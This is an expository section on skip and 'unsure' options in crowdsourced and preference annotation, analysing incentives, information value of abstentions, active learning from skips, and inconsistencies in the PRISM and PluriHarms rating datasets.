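An annotator can paste a hard question into a language model and copy the answer, which may take less effort than thinking and pay better than skipping. If she believes the model is right 85% of the time and $T$ is 0.75, she maximizes her expected pay by submitting its answer to every question she doesn't know. Gold questions won't discourage this, because a correct answer earns the same whether it came from her or the model.

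If an annotator copies a model's answer, the requester may get a more accurate label, but he doesn't learn that she didn't know. He also loses much of the benefit of asking several people. If three annotators are each right 85% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right about 94% of the time. If all three copy the same model, and it is also right 85% of the time, their majority vote is right only 85% of the time, and the requester could have asked the model himself for far less money.

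A worker's confidence also becomes less useful when she relies on a model. When she works alone, she knows to be careful if a photograph is blurry or a word is unfamiliar. If the model's wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones, she has no such cue and will feel equally sure of both. Adding gold questions that current models get wrong would give her a financial reason to check the model's answers, though the requester would have to replace those questions as models improved.

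### Design changes that researchers have tried

The simplest change is to make the skip option visible. In Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment, all respondents knew before starting that they could leave any question blank. The group without a "don't know" button left 10 of 19,240 answers blank, while the group with the button gave 2,868 non-answers out of the same number. Permission to skip evidently does not replace a button, even when there is no penalty for leaving a blank. One respondent who had chosen "don't know" on the estate tax, and later met the same question without that option, wrote to the researchers that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid". Shah and Zhou said they would reject work that left any question unmarked, so annotators could skip only by deliberately choosing "I'm not sure".

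Another approach changes how the requester combines answers rather than how annotators behave. Geng and colleagues assume that some spammers skip everything and others answer everything at random. They estimate the number of spammers by comparing how many people did either with how many they would expect from everyone else's skip rate. They then give less weight to people who answered everything. In simulations with 50 annotators, 14 of them spammers, this beat both majority voting without a skip option and discarding everyone who answered everything. It also avoids accusing honest people of cheating. However, the method can't distinguish an expert who knows all the answers from a spammer who never skips, so it would suit hard tasks better than easy ones.

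A requester can also ask annotators directly how certain they need to be before they answer. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* asked participants this in three experiments about hypothetical tests. If annotators say 90% when $T$ is 0.75, the requester learns before paying for any labels that they are too cautious. The requester should then check their accuracy on gold questions they were barely willing to answer, because people who feel 90% certain may be right only 70% of the time.

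## How much information does a skip lose, and how much does it carry?

Suppose three annotators answer the same two-option question independently. One is right 90% of the time on questions of this kind, and the other two are right 55% of the time. A majority vote is right when at least two of them are, which has a probability of

$$0.9\,(1-0.45^2) + 0.1\times 0.55^2 = 74.8\%.$$

The two weaker annotators sometimes agree on the wrong answer and outvote the good annotator. If they skip, her answer decides the label, which is then right 90% of the time.

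A requester who knows how accurate each person is can do just as well without skips, because a weak vote does no harm when it has the right weight. He weights each vote by its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is about 2.2 for the good annotator and 0.2 for each of the others. The other two votes total only 0.4, so they can never outvote her, and the weighted vote is also right 90% of the time. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (2014) gives an example with six bad workers in the crowd, where the best weights cut the error rate of the combined answer from about 2% to about 1%.

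But the requester needs to know how accurate each person is on each question, and Geng and colleagues point out that requesters don't have this information. Suppose the three annotators label photographs, and one knows birds, another cars and the third buildings. Each is right 90% of the time in her own field and 55% elsewhere. If the fields are equally common, each gets two-thirds of the gold questions right, so the requester gives them equal weights and his accuracy is back to 74.8%. But each annotator can tell whether a photograph is in her field. She can pass that knowledge on to the requester by skipping, which is most useful when he has no other way of getting it.

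### What an unsure answer is worth

A skip also discards whatever the annotator did know. We can measure the loss in bits, where one bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right carries

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is about 0.007 bits for a 55% answer, 0.12 for a 70% answer and 0.53 for a 90% answer. It would take at least 17 independent answers at 55% to carry as much information as one at 70%, and a majority vote would need about 27 of them to be right 70% of the time. The requester therefore loses almost nothing when someone skips at 55%, but he loses something useful when she skips at 70%.

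In one of the crowds Shah and Zhou simulated, workers' confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Under forced choice, the requester can't tell the good answers from the guesses and has to treat every answer as 75% reliable, so each is worth 0.189 bits. With a skip threshold of 0.7, workers answer 60% of requests, and those answers are right 85% of the time on average. Each answer then carries 0.39 bits, or 0.234 bits per request.

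| Skip threshold | Share of requests answered | Bits per request, skips left blank | Bits per request, with a best guess after each skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 100% | 0.189 | – |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0.222 | 0.224 |
| 0.7 | 60% | 0.234 | 0.246 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 0.212 | 0.252 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 0.143 | 0.238 |

At a threshold of 0.9, four out of five requests come back blank, so the requester gets less information than from forced choice. The last column shows how much he gets if annotators also give an unpaid best guess after each skip and he records these guesses separately. He then gets more information than from forced choice at every threshold in the table, because he keeps the weak answers and knows they are weak. If he knew each annotator's exact confidence, he would get 0.279 bits per request.

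### When a paid skip lowers the total cost

The table assumes that a request costs the same whether or not it brings an answer. Ding and Zhou make the same assumption and ask when an unsure option reduces the number of responses a requester has to buy. They calculate how many responses are enough for a majority vote on a two-option question to reach a chosen reliability. Let $\mu$ be the average accuracy of the crowd, and $\eta$ the share of people whose accuracy is at least $T$. The main terms in the two costs are

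$$\frac{1}{(2\mu-1)^2}\ \text{ without the option,} \qquad \frac{1}{(2T-1)^2\,\eta}\ \text{ with it.}$$

The second formula describes an ideal case, in which the requester accepts labels only from people whose accuracy is at least $T$. On these terms, the option saves money if

$$\eta > \left(\frac{2\mu-1}{2T-1}\right)^2.$$

With an average accuracy of 55% and $T=0.8$, the right-hand side is about 0.028, so only one person in 36 needs to reach 80% accuracy. If one in five does, the cost term falls from 100 to about 14. A crowd that is barely better than chance needs so many votes that paying most of its members to skip costs much less.

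Better crowds gain less from a skip option. In the evenly spread crowd from the table, the cost term is 4 without the option and at least 6.75 with it, whatever the threshold. The figure of 6.75 is too pessimistic, because Ding and Zhou's bound treats everyone above the threshold as if they were only just above it. At $T=0.7$, the people who answer are right 85% of the time, and using that accuracy lowers the term with the option to 3.4, about 15% less than without it. Both terms also come from upper bounds on the cost and leave out constant factors, so the condition is a better guide to large savings than to small ones.

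Ding and Zhou show that large savings are possible when accuracy varies a lot within the crowd and enough of the variation is at the top. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance, they set the threshold at

$$T = \mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1-\sqrt{1-4\sigma^2}}.$$

The more people differ, the higher the requester can set the threshold and still find enough people who will answer. For two simulated crowds with an average accuracy of 52%, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.79 when the variance is 0.122 and 0.68 when it is 0.048.

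The requester can't see accuracy and has to rely on workers' confidence, so Ding and Zhou assume that accurate people are more likely than others to feel confident enough to answer. They also require people to get a few gold questions right before starting, though one was enough in their simulations. Even one question raises the average accuracy from $\mu$ to $\mu+\sigma^2/\mu$ among those who pass, or from 52% to about 76% in the more varied of those two crowds.

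Everyone in the simulations took this test, and the unsure option still reduced the number of annotators needed, with the largest reduction in the most varied crowd. But Ding and Zhou say they collected the same number of *returned* labels for each method. If that count excludes skips, the comparison overstates the unsure option's benefit, because the requester pays for skips too.

They also propose finding the threshold by trial and error. The program tries values of $T$ from 0.55 to 1 on successive annotators. Each value scores $(2T-1)^2$ when the annotator answers and zero when she skips, and the program increasingly picks the value with the best average score. This needs no answer key, but it again assumes that everyone who answers has an accuracy of only $T$. In the evenly spread crowd, it would settle on 0.85, which gives the requester about 0.185 bits per request, slightly less than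 forced choice.

### Combining answers when people skip

The simplest way to handle a skip on a single yes/no question is to leave it out of the vote. When a larger task is split into several questions, a worker who skips one can still narrow the possibilities by answering another. *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?* (Li and Varshney, 2017) describes a requester who wants to know which of four Hindi consonants a speaker used. The requester asks whether the sound is voiced and whether it is aspirated (followed by a puff of breath). An Italian speaker can't hear aspiration, so she skips that question, but her answer about voicing narrows the four consonants to two. A Bengali speaker can probably answer both questions.

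The requester then has to combine a vote for one consonant with a vote for a pair. *Multi-object Classification via Crowdsourcing with a Reject Option* (Li, Vempaty and colleagues, 2016) had proposed a weighted vote for this. In Li and Varshney's version, an annotator who answers $n$ of the yes/no questions gives a weight of $\mu^{-n}$ to every class that fits her answers, where $\mu$ is now the average accuracy of the answers people choose to give. If $\mu$ is 0.8, a vote based on three answers has a weight of 1.95, and a vote based on one answer has a weight of 1.25. Li and Varshney consider this sensible because better annotators can answer more questions.

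The weights probably don't help under the paper's own assumptions. Its calculation of how often the result will be right gives every answer the same chance $\mu$ of being correct, however many questions the annotator answered. Someone who answers everything is then no more reliable on any one question than someone who answers only that one, so the best possible vote on each question counts all the answers given equally. In the paper's simulations, the weighted vote clearly beat a majority vote without a skip option, but this doesn't show that the weights were responsible. Giving extra weight to people who answer more makes sense only if they are more accurate, and the five people who sorted tweets for Zhong and colleagues showed no consistent link between answering more and being more accurate.

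Li and Varshney's main claim is that requesters should offer a skip option but not ask for confidence, because confidence reported on a scale with a few levels does not improve the result. Under their rule, an annotator's weight depends only on how many questions she answered. The requester uses reported confidence only to estimate $\mu$, and the estimate is poor. With four levels, he counts every report in the top quarter of the scale as 87.5%, so his estimate stays at 87.5% even when the crowd is right 95% of the time. Gold questions gave the best estimates overall.

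However, he could use each report to weight the answer that came with it. In the opening example, the good annotator would choose the top level, between 75% and 100%, and the other two the level below. Taking the middle of each range gives log-odds of 1.95 for her and 0.51 for each of them, so her answer still outweighs theirs combined and the result is right 90% of the time, compared with 74.8% for a plain majority. Li and Varshney have therefore shown only that coarse confidence is a poor way to estimate the crowd's average accuracy, which is much narrower than their claim. A better argument against relying on it is that people misjudge how likely they are to be right.

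### Learning from where people skip

Requesters often use labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts new items into classes. Skips can also be useful in training, because they show which items people find hard. *Learning with Unsure Responses* reports that unsure responses make up about 10% to 30% of real datasets and that earlier training methods ignored them. The paper uses them in training on the grounds that the items people are unsure about lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, where it switches from one class to the other.

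A skipped item differs from one nobody has looked at. *Binary classification with ambiguous training data* (2020) points out that ambiguous items are difficult, while unlabelled ones may not be. The requester also should not simply make "ambiguous" a third class, because the finished classifier is meant to choose between the original two.

*Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) works out how much a program can learn from skips alone. In the simplest case, items lie along a line from 0 to 1, and a boundary separates "no" on the left from "yes" on the right. For example, the items could be comments ordered by rudeness, and the program has to find the point at which people start calling them abusive. It chooses which comments to ask about, and annotators skip more often near the boundary.

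The program keeps an interval that should contain the boundary and repeatedly asks about the points one quarter, one half and three quarters along it. If people answer significantly more often at the one-quarter point than at the middle, the boundary must be closer to the middle, so the program can drop the leftmost quarter of the interval. It can also drop that quarter if the answers at the one-quarter point are mostly "no". It uses whichever evidence becomes significant first, then starts again on the shorter interval.

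How much skips help depends on how skipping and errors change near the boundary. Suppose that at a small distance $\Delta$ from it, annotators answer with a probability proportional to $\Delta^\alpha$, and their advantage over a coin flip is proportional to $\Delta^\beta$. The number of queries needed to find the boundary to within $\epsilon$ then grows roughly as $\epsilon^{-(\alpha+2\beta)}$ for a program that relies on labels, but only as about $\epsilon^{-\alpha}$ for one that uses the skips. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, making the estimate ten times more precise takes about a thousand times as many queries with labels and ten times as many with skips. Close to the boundary, labels are nearly random, but almost everyone skips, so even a few answers at a neighbouring point stand out.

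This works only if the skip rate keeps rising all the way to the boundary. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, people skip 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. The skips can't show where in that range the boundary is, so the program has to use the labels instead.

Yan and colleagues also say that a noisy label might mislead the program but an abstention never does. This holds if, as they assume, people are at least as likely to skip items close to the boundary as items farther away. That assumption could fail if annotators skip the rudest comments because they find them unpleasant to read. The program may then look for the boundary among comments that everyone agrees are abusive. The program also needs many independent responses at nearly the same point, so a requester would have to ask many people about very similar items.

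### How much a skip adds to a label

Yan and colleagues' program ends up relying mostly on either labels or skips. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, derive a formula that adds the two kinds of information together. They use Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine the parameters of a model. Let $r(y)$ be the probability that an annotator answers an item with features $y$. Asking about this item contributes

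$$K(y) = r(y)\,J(y) + r(y)\,\{1-r(y)\}\,q(y)\,q(y)^{\top}.$$

The first term is the information in a label, $J(y)$, multiplied by the chance of getting one. The second term is the information in whether the annotator answers at all, where $q(y)$ measures how much the log-odds of an answer would change if the parameters changed slightly. If annotators skip more when an item is close to the boundary, the pattern of skips is evidence about where the boundary is.

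The second term is zero if annotators skip for reasons that have nothing to do with the classification. It also shrinks towards zero when they almost always answer or almost always skip, because the requester can predict what they will do. Even when it is positive, some of it may be unusable. The requester has to use the same responses to estimate how often annotators skip in general and how strongly they react to difficulty. If a change in these habits could explain the skips just as well as a change in the boundary, the skips add nothing to what the requester knows about the boundary.

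In the paper's main example, the classifier has two classes, and annotators skip more often when the correct class is less certain. An individual skip is uninformative at the boundary between the classes, because uncertainty peaks there and a tiny shift in the class probabilities hardly changes it. Skips are more informative for items a little further away. In the simulation where skipping depended most on difficulty, the paper's formulas imply that for an item with a 73% chance of belonging to the likelier class, the response, whether a label or a skip, has about 3.7 times the expected information of the label alone, before accounting for what the requester has to learn about the annotators' habits.

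Their simulations suggest that much of this remains usable. They compared crowds that answered 40% of items overall but differed in how strongly skipping depended on difficulty. With 900 randomly chosen queries, the classifier's error was 0.098 percentage points above the lowest achievable rate when skips were unrelated to difficulty, and 0.033 points above it when they were strongly related. This excess error also fell by about two-thirds with 300 and 600 queries. The requester received about as many labels in each case, and fewer of them came from near the boundary when people skipped the hard items, so the improvement must have come from the skips. The improvement was very small in absolute terms and depended on fitting the right model of how people skip.

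Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan mainly wanted to know whether a program should account for skips when choosing its questions. They compared their full rule with one that ignored the second term when choosing questions but still used the skips to train the classifier. The difference was clear in only one of six settings where skips depended on difficulty. With a moderate dependence and 900 queries, the full rule reduced the excess error by 23%, or about 0.011 percentage points. A program therefore gets most of the benefit of skips by using them in training, and gains little more by also using them to choose questions.

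Ahfock and McLachlan (2020) describe an apparent paradox in which a classifier trained with some labels missing can have a lower expected error than one trained on the same items with every label present. A label shows which side of the classification boundary an item is on, while a skip gives a hint of how far the item is from it. The skips make up for the lost labels only if they depend strongly enough on difficulty. *Informative Label Missingness in Multiclass Classification Information Geometry and Excess Risk* (2026) finds that when skipping depends only slightly on difficulty, the change in label information is proportional to the strength of the dependence, but the information in the skips is proportional to its square. If the dependence is ten times weaker, the change in label information is ten times smaller, but the information in the skips is a hundred times smaller.

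### Skips on real complaints

Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan also tried their method on skips by real people. They used 2,999 consumer complaints about financial products from *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026), in which ten crowd workers sorted complaints into six categories, such as mortgages and student loans. Individual workers answered between about 75% and 97% of the 2,999 complaints. To see whether skipping depended on difficulty, Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan ranked the complaints by how uncertain a classifier was about each one. Workers answered 97.2% of the easiest tenth and 82.7% of the hardest tenth, so they were about six times as likely to skip the hardest complaints as the easiest.

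The experiment compared several ways of choosing which complaints to ask about. All started with the same 300 queries and then made up to 600 more. The table shows the share of new complaints that the resulting classifier got wrong.

| How the program chose complaints | Error after 150 more queries | After 300 | After 450 | After 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 26.0% | 25.4% | 25.0% | 24.7% |
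| Those the classifier was least sure of | 24.6% | 24.1% | 23.8% | 23.5% |
| By the value of the label, allowing for skips | 25.8% | 24.4% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| By the value of the label and of the skip itself | 25.8% | 24.3% | 23.5% | 23.1% |

The last method did best with 450 or 600 extra queries, but simply asking about the most uncertain complaints did better with 150 or 300. The last method's advantage over the third was statistically significant at the two larger budgets. At 600 queries it was 0.12 percentage points, or about one complaint in a test set of 900. When Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan analysed the ten annotators separately, the improvement was significant for only one. The two methods also used different calculations for the information they had already collected, so we can't attribute even this small difference entirely to the value of the skips.

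They also assumed that returned labels are correct, so whenever an annotator answered, the program received the official category instead of the one she had chosen. This let them study skipping on its own, but it removed a large source of error, since the workers' own labels were apparently right only about 78% of the time. Mistakes would make each answer less valuable and could make skips relatively more useful. They could also hide the connection between skipping and difficulty if some people confidently answer hard complaints wrongly. We can't tell from the experiment which effect is larger.

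The workers differed a lot in how often they skipped, so a requester who wants to use skips should record who made them. A skip by someone who answers 97% of complaints is stronger evidence of a hard complaint than a skip by someone who answers 75%. *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019) describes a related method, in which a program learns to classify while also learning how often an annotator abstains.

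### When skipping depends on the answer

A requester who discards skipped items ends up with too few hard ones in the sample. In the complaints data this distortion is mild. If the answer rate fell steadily from the easiest tenth to the hardest, the hardest tenth would still supply about 9% of the answers. The distortion also need not bias the classifier if people are equally likely to skip complaints with the same observable features, whatever the correct category. Statisticians call such labels missing at random, although the skips may follow a clear pattern. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan assume throughout that labels are missing at random.

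The assumption fails if people find one answer harder to give than another. Take 100 borderline comments that a classifier can't tell apart, 50 abusive and 50 harmless. Suppose annotators can tell them apart but don't like accusing people, so they skip 40% of the abusive comments and 10% of the harmless ones. The requester receives 30 "abusive" labels and 45 "harmless" ones. All of them are correct, yet a classifier trained on them will learn that 40% of such comments are abusive instead of 50%.

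Hiring more annotators with the same habits doesn't help, because they will skip the same kinds of comments. The requester can detect the problem with gold questions only by comparing how often annotators skip the abusive ones and the harmless ones, since every answer they do give is right. He could also send a random sample of the skipped comments to an expert, who would find that 80% of them are abusive.

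## What can it mean when an annotator does not choose between two responses?

An annotator who skips labelling a photograph of a bridge is usually unsure of the right answer. There may be quite different reasons for skipping a choice between two model responses, and knowing the reason would change what the requester does.

### Five reasons for not choosing

The annotator may have compared the responses and found them equally good. For example, a user might ask for the capital of Australia, and both responses might correctly name Canberra in slightly different words.

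An annotator may also not choose because each response is better in a different respect. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. One response tells him to see a doctor and lists depression, diabetes and a brain tumour as possible causes. Another assures him that he is healthy and just needs rest. An annotator who cares about both accuracy and the user's anxiety may be unable to weigh one against the other. Fixing a typo in one response helps to distinguish this from a tie. If the two responses are exactly equal, the fix should make that response the winner, but an annotator torn between the honest reply and the calming one will probably still be torn.

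The annotator may lack the knowledge to judge, for example when the responses are two programs in a language she can't read. One may be much better, and somebody else could tell her which.

An annotator may also have no preference. Suppose one response uses the user's first name and the other doesn't. She understands both and has nothing to look up, but she doesn't care how an assistant addresses people. If she has to choose, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow.

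Finally, the annotator may not choose because of the content itself. Given two stories about children tormenting a cat, she may be able to say which is better written but not want to read them closely, or she may think the assistant should have written neither.

A single skip button gives the requester the same blank in all five cases. He could distinguish them by asking for the reason with a second click. Without the reason, he doesn't know what to do next, and a reward for skipping will not select the same kind of person in each case. Suppose he marks the winners of some gold comparisons himself, as with the goldfish poems, and pays 10 cents for a match, 7 cents for a skip and nothing for a mismatch.

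| Why she doesn't want to choose | What the requester could usefully do | Who gains by skipping |
|---|---|---|
| The responses are equally good | Record a tie | People who see no difference he would care about |
| Each is better in a different respect | Say which quality matters more, or ask about each one separately | People who can't guess his priorities |
| She lacks the knowledge | Ask an expert | People who know that they don't know |
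| She has no opinion | Drop the comparison, or ask someone who has one | People who can't guess which answer he marked |
| She declines the content | Ask someone who is willing to read it | People who find the content most unpleasant |

The reward works as intended when an annotator lacks knowledge, but it can easily fail in the other cases. An annotator who can't weigh accuracy against comfort, or has no opinion about first names, will still answer if she is more than 70% sure which reply he marked. If reading about cruelty bothers an annotator as much as losing 2 cents, she needs to be 90% sure of a match before answering pays, because answering now has to earn her more than 9 cents on average instead of 7. The labels on cruel stories will therefore come disproportionately from people who don't mind reading them. Some people will also skip in all five cases to save effort.

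### What undecided people do when they have to choose

A requester who doesn't know why people skipped might leave the skips out or count each as half a vote for each option. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested both approaches with a survey that asked which of two patients should get a kidney, given each patient's age, weekly alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. Sixty people had to choose a patient in all 15 questions, while another 62 could choose to flip a coin instead.

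| Group and method of counting | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | 83.4% |
| Could flip a coin, 275 flips left out | 581 | 74 | 88.7% |
| Could flip a coin, flips split evenly | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77.3% |

Neither method reproduces the forced-choice result. Both differences have $p$-values below 0.01, though these are probably too low because each person gave 15 answers. To match the forced-choice share, about 71% of the coin flips would have to go to the more popular patient. Many people who would rather flip a coin therefore lean one way, and making them choose reveals it.

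It is less clear whether the requester should want that information. McElfresh and colleagues describe two possible kidney recipients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most people who were allowed to flip a coin did so. They saw the difference but apparently didn't think it should decide the matter. Forced choices hide this judgment. If 90% of annotators pick one response because of a trivial advantage, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a score about 2.2 higher, the same gap as if those annotators had thought it far better.

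In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues tried to work out why people flip the coin. They wrote down several models, each of which gives a score to choosing the first patient, choosing the second and flipping. The probability of each response is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. In the simplest model, people flip when the difference is small. If $d$ is the first patient's advantage and $\lambda$ is the person's liking for the coin, then

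$$P(\text{flip}) = \frac{e^{\lambda}}{e^{\lambda}+e^{d}+e^{-d}}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, she flips 58% of the time when the patients are equal and 27% of the time when $d$ is 2. In other models she flips when both patients seem deserving, when neither does, or when neither is better in every respect. For completeness, the paper also includes a model in which she flips when the difference is large.

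Each participant answered 40 questions, and McElfresh and colleagues used half of them to fit the models. Among the 106 people who flipped at least once, the small-difference model fitted best for 29, the both-deserving model for 22, the large-difference model for 11 and the neither-deserving model for 8. The model based on conflicting features was not the best fit for anyone. For the other 36 people, the best fit was one of three comparison models that were not designed to explain indecision, and for 30 of them it was a small neural network.

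They conclude that people are indecisive for different reasons. That is plausible, but this study is weak evidence for it. With 20 answers per person, different models could fit different people best by chance, even if everyone decided in the same way. On the other 20 answers, the five indecision models typically gave a person's actual response a probability of 39% to 44%, compared with 33% for guessing among three options. The neural network did slightly worse than guessing.

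A coin flip also differs from a skip because it gives both patients an equal chance, which some people may consider fair, while a skip gives nothing to anyone. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which puts similar dilemmas to language models, describes indecision and disagreement among people as pervasive even in controlled experiments.

### Are choices more consistent when people can defer?

If people answer arbitrarily when they have to choose, their answers should contradict each other more often. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) tested this with real goods in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*. They begin with a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to a shop to buy an encyclopaedia, found two attractive ones and bought neither, though he would have bought either if it had been the only one there.

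Their participants saw 26 menus, each with two to five headsets of similar price but different strengths. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each participant made a final choice from one randomly drawn menu, and one in four won the headset they chose. Winners started with £7 and lost £4 of it if they had changed their minds since first seeing the menu, or £1 if they had deferred. In a second experiment, they started with £8 and the charges were £6 for switching and 50 pence for deferring. Unlike a paid skip, deferring cost money, but less than choosing and then switching. About 35% of the people who could defer did so at least once.

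Costa-Gomes and colleagues call someone's choices consistent if a single ranking of the headsets could explain all of them. For example, someone who chooses headset A over B from one menu and B over A from another is inconsistent. Across both experiments, 71% of the 154 people who could defer were fully consistent, compared with 57% of the 128 who had to choose ($p = 0.018$). The gap was 14 percentage points in each experiment, but neither experiment was large enough for the gap to be statistically significant on its own.

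Much of this gap may arise because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. To correct for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated people choosing at random from the same menus. About 10% of the simulated people passed the test in the deferral group and practically none did in the forced-choice group. Subtracting these rates from the real participants' pass rates leaves 61% against 57%. This 4-point difference is smaller than the sampling error for groups of this size, so the evidence that deferral improves the remaining choices is much weaker than the 14-point gap suggests.

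Costa-Gomes and colleagues also excluded 58 people from the deferral group of the first experiment, leaving 86, because they had deferred even when the menu contained only one headset. They say that including these people makes the results stronger.

Among the third of people who described themselves as most indecisive in a questionnaire, 78% were consistent when they could defer and 47% when they couldn't. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 72% and 70%. A skip option may therefore mainly help indecisive people, though part of the effect could again come from their making fewer choices.

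A third experiment is closer to preference annotation because every choice was between two options, both money lotteries. It found no overall difference in consistency between people who could defer and people who couldn't.

Forcing people to choose may also help them discover what they want. The odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu in the forced-choice group, while the other group showed no clear improvement. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded everyone's first five choices, the gap between the groups shrank from 14 points to 8. A requester who requires a choice could at least treat the first few as practice.

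### Answers from people who have no opinion

Annotators often have to judge things they have never thought about, such as how an assistant should respond to a question about a controversial celebrity. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of the annotators' answers express no preference at all. They base this on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that when people answered the same political question months apart, their two answers were often only weakly related. Researchers call an answer a non-attitude when the person giving it has no opinion on the question. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

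When an annotator has a constructed preference, she does care about something relevant, but she forms her judgement on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, a treatment with a 90% survival rate can seem better than one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are the same. Ghafouri and colleagues consider a constructed preference weak evidence of what someone values and a non-attitude no evidence.

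Repeating questions has been proposed as a way to detect both indifference and weak preference, but the repeat rate alone can't separate them. Suppose an annotator sees the same comparisons twice and makes the same choice on 80% of them. She may have firm preferences on 60% of the comparisons and choose at random on the rest, since $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. Or she may have a moderate preference on every comparison and pick the response she prefers 89% of the time, since $0.89^2 + 0.11^2 \approx 0.8$. The requester would want her to skip 40% of the comparisons in the first case and perhaps none in the second.

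A skip button will identify non-attitudes only if annotators notice that they have no opinion and are willing to admit it. It is even less likely to identify constructed preferences, because the annotator has an answer by the time she finishes thinking and may feel sure of it.

### Identical replies with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two existing datasets collected for AI alignment. For the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to language models and rate the replies. Participants positioned a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software converted its position to a score from 1 to 100 without showing them the number.

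Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of near-identical items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 pairs, including 44 in which the prompt, reply and model were all the same and the scores differed by 35 points on average. They then sorted the cases by what they thought had gone wrong.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
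| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that merely repeats the user's words | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

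The scores are strange, but the classification depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. They called a case a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't think of a plausible preference behind it, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk ended up in that category.

Some of the differences could come from the interface. PRISM showed up to four replies to a user's first message, so an annotator may have given a greeting a low score because a warmer one was next to it. In later turns it showed two replies from the same model, so identical replies could have appeared side by side instead of on separate occasions. Kirk and colleagues warn that the slider adds some noise to each person's ratings.

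It is also hard to say how common the problem is. In their main text, Ghafouri and colleagues report inconsistent scores for 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%). Their appendix gives 24,138 of 43,933 (55%), at what they describe as the same similarity threshold. The larger count may include different replies to the same prompt, which an annotator has good reason to score differently. The 44 cases can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

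### Ratings of harm

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores for prompts with similar meanings. On three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, an annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

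In the most extreme case, one person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to increase its power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Annotators as a group also rated the first request as more harmful, by 15 points. Many of them evidently saw a difference that the researchers didn't, so some of the apparent inconsistency may be disagreement about whether the prompts are equivalent.

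Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects the final labels. For each annotator and type of harm, they divided the variance of her ratings by the variance expected from the same number of her ratings picked at random. They treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency. Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the others did. With panels of five and a harm threshold of 50, filtering out annotators with high ratios reportedly flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

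That figure probably overstates the effect of filtering. According to the paper's appendix, 17 of 150 verdicts (about 11%) changed when only the low-ratio half voted, and 11 changed when only the high-ratio half did. The headline figure seems to add the two counts, although only the first comes from removing the annotators with high ratios.

Some flips would also occur with any small panel. Li and colleagues chose many borderline prompts for PluriHarms. If 55% of people consider a prompt harmful, the majority of a random panel of five will agree with them only 59% of the time.

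More seriously, the ratio doesn't measure whether someone would give the same answer twice. An annotator who gives 90 to every prompt about crime gets a low ratio for that topic, while one who gives 10 to a mild question about crime and 90 to a request for help committing a crime gets a high ratio, though she may be reading more carefully. Filtering by this ratio could therefore keep people who apply blanket rules and remove people who make distinctions, which would help explain why the remaining annotators are stricter.

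### Inattention and noise

Annotators may not have been paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they depend on the content and wording of the item. A few careless people therefore can't explain all the inconsistencies, but annotators may still be inattentive to particular items. A conscientious annotator may read a medical answer closely and barely glance at a greeting. Such inattention matters for a skip option, because someone who hasn't read a reply properly won't realise that she has no opinion of it.

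Others might accept that the answers are noisy but argue that better statistical models can handle the noise. A reward model can account for differences in annotator reliability and item difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist but object that they treat different problems as different amounts of noise. A non-attitude contains no preference to recover, while a constructed preference may be informative as long as the wording stays the same.

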